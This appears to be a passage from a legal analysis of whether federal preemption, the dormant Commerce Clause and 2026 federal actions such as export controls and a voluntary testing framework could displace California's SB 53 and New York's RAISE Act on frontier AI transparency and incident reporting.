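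The Supreme Court ruled against something similar in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). Patients injured by screws surgeons had placed in their spines sued a consulting firm, claiming that it had lied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get the screws onto the market. The Court held that federal law preempted the claims. It called the relationship between a federal agency and a company it regulates "inherently federal in character" and reasoned that the FDA had its own powers to punish fraud and needed discretion in using them. State lawsuits might also lead companies to send the agency large numbers of unnecessary documents to protect themselves.

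Suppose that CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, issues guidance on incident reports and Cal OES designates that guidance. A developer reports an incident in which an engineer ignored two warnings, but the report mentions only one. CAISI considers the report adequate. California's Attorney General disagrees and sues for a penalty. The developer would argue that only CAISI should decide whether the report satisfied CAISI's guidance. It could also argue that fear of state penalties would make companies send CAISI far more material than CAISI wants.

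California's best reply is that the developer owes the duty to the state. The state already requires incident reports, and the developer chose a different way to meet that requirement. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed states to provide remedies for breaches of state duties that match federal ones. The California Supreme Court went further in the *Farm Raised Salmon Cases* (2008). California had copied the federal labeling rule into its own law, and the court let customers sue under the state version over stores' alleged failure to disclose artificial coloring in fish.

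The developer's argument would be weakest if the federal standard were voluntary guidance, because CAISI would have no penalties for state enforcement to disrupt. It would be stronger if Congress passed a reporting law with federal penalties and let an agency decide when to seek them. A case about whether the developer misled CAISI would closely resemble *Buckman*, but the state would have an easier case if the developer never filed a report, since a judge could decide it without asking what CAISI believed.

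New York has a firmer basis for enforcement than California because it requires developers to send copies of their reports to the New York office. If a developer gave false information in one of those reports, the state could sue over the false statement to its own officials. The copy requirement could also create a conflict over classified material.

Losing on this point would not damage either law much. A court could invalidate the enforcement clause, or the whole option, and leave the ordinary duty to report to the state in place. Both laws have severability clauses that support this result. But developers would then lose the provision meant to spare them duplicate reports.

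### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have long held that this power limits state laws even when Congress has not acted. The task force can use this rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, to challenge state AI laws, though it is separate from preemption.

When the Supreme Court upheld California's pork law in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), all nine justices declined to hold that a law is almost automatically invalid if it affects business in other states. The majority said the main purpose of the dormant Commerce Clause is to stop states from favoring their own businesses over outsiders. SB 53 does not favor California businesses. Most of the companies that bear its heaviest duties are in California, so it burdens the state's own industry at least as much as anyone else's.

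A challenger could still argue that a law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which Arizona had ordered a company to pack its cantaloupes inside the state. The company had a packing plant just across the border in California, and building another would have cost about $200,000. The Supreme Court found that Arizona's interest in having its name on the boxes did not justify the expense. The challengers in the pork case lost, but six justices supported keeping some form of this test.

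*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that the dormant Commerce Clause is "far from dormant" and that some state AI proposals may violate it. That is a fair reading of the votes in the pork case, but the argument is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Writing and publishing safety documents costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and a court would probably count preventing mass casualties as a serious local benefit.

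Frazier's point about separate training runs would matter under *Pike* only if a state law dictated how to train a model.

The deference provisions help more directly under *Pike* than against field preemption, because a court applying *Pike* must weigh a law's burdens. Redaction makes publication less burdensome by protecting trade secrets. The federal-compliance option could do the same for incident reporting, although a court would probably give that option little weight until an office had designated a standard.

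Differences between state laws are a problem only if a company cannot reasonably comply with both. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring trucks to have curved mudguards. Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck crossing between the two states needed its equipment changed. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours can satisfy both New York and California, and it can write a single framework detailed enough for both. California also doesn't require companies to publish anything that New York requires them to keep secret, which would create a real problem.

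### What federal action in 2026 adds

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how the federal government began in June 2026 to directly influence which frontier models companies could release. The President's 2 June order for a voluntary testing framework stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

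Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but its effect was much broader. Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government.

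Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch in July. The administration reportedly finished the testing framework in early August.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Because the framework is still secret, Conner writes, it is unclear which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In the earlier article for the Center for American Progress, Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but argues that the President has taken control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is harsher, calling the system "arbitrary"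 and "post-hoc".

These measures show that the federal government can exert great pressure on developers. Their power to displace state law depends on their legal basis.

| Federal action | Legal basis | Could it displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | The President's authority over federal agencies | No |
| Voluntary testing framework | June 2026 order, which disclaims licensing | No |
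| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Federal export-control law | Yes, where a state duty conflicts with the controls |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's voluntary agreement | No |

Federal lawyers would have trouble relying on the testing framework. A company that joins a voluntary framework has not come under a federal rule that could conflict with a state one. If the framework is mandatory in practice, the government would have to explain why the order says otherwise and what legal authority it had to impose the requirement. An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. A program with that weakness provides poor support for field preemption, which depends on how thoroughly federal law regulates a subject.

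The export controls are different, because Congress has authorized the executive branch to restrict exports of sensitive technology. A valid order under that authority prevails over a state duty to disclose the same information. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to keep a model available, give foreigners access to it or release it by a particular date. So when Commerce forced Anthropic's models offline, the company could obey the order without breaking any state transparency rule.

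Publication is the most likely source of conflict, since foreigners can read anything on a public website. If a transparency report would reveal technology covered by an export order, the developer could redact those details under the provision that allows redactions to comply with federal law. Confidential filings need more care because export-control rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Submitting a detailed internal-use summary could therefore conflict with those rules if a state employee who read it was not a US citizen or permanent resident. The developer could usually avoid this by leaving technical instructions out of the summary.

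Federal testing could create a smaller conflict. A large developer's transparency report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risk, but a federal agency that tests a model might want its role kept secret. In California, the contract clause might allow a secrecy term in the testing agreement to override the disclosure duty, if the agreement counted as a contract. In New York, the developer would have to rely on the redaction clause.

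Federal practice in 2026 therefore strengthens the political case for exclusive federal control more than the legal case. It shows that federal officials can act quickly against a particular model, but a court deciding whether a state law is preempted would ask what Congress had authorized those officials to do. Officials could strengthen their position by publishing binding rules under an existing statute, though a developer or a state could then argue that the statute doesn't authorize them.

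### Deference as protection and as concession

Supporters of the two laws can argue that the deference provisions leave judges fewer conflicts to resolve. In a dispute over classified information, a defense contract or a federal secrecy order, a court could excuse the developer from the disputed duty and leave the rest of the law in force. This is especially true in California, whose law includes the contract and preemption clauses that New York omitted.

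Opponents can reply that these provisions depend on a state power that may not exist. The Supreme Court found Arizona's alien-registration penalty preempted even though it adopted federal standards, and Massachusetts's Burma sanctions law preempted even though it shared Congress's goals.

A challenger might also treat the provisions, along with Newsom's message about joint work with the federal government, as an admission that California was legislating on a federal subject. This is weak evidence of preemption, because preemption depends on what Congress or the Constitution has taken away from the states, and California's legislature and governor cannot decide that for Congress. Joint work also implies that the state has a role. States often accept federal standards in their own laws, as California did with food labeling, without giving up the power to regulate.

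The admission could matter more where a court considers the state's purpose, as courts did in the California nuclear case and in *Movsesian*. A judge who thought SB 53 was really meant to influence competition with China would view it less favorably than one who thought it was meant to protect Californians from poisoning or power failures. But the redaction clause protects national security from a side effect of publication, much as a court may seal classified evidence in an ordinary lawsuit, and that does not make national defense the law's purpose.

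How much the provisions would help depends mainly on what Congress does. They add little protection now, because there is almost no federal AI safety law for the states to conflict with, and they would add none against a statute that expressly barred states from regulating frontier developers. They would help most if Congress created a federal reporting system without clearly saying what should happen to the states' systems. Jung thinks a Senate bill making CAISI the center of federal work on AI could eventually let federal agencies occupy the whole field. But the bill would have CAISI help agencies develop voluntary best practices, and a court would need more than that to find that Congress had excluded the states. If those practices included incident reporting, Cal OES and the New York office could designate them, and a judge could then see the option working as its drafters intended.
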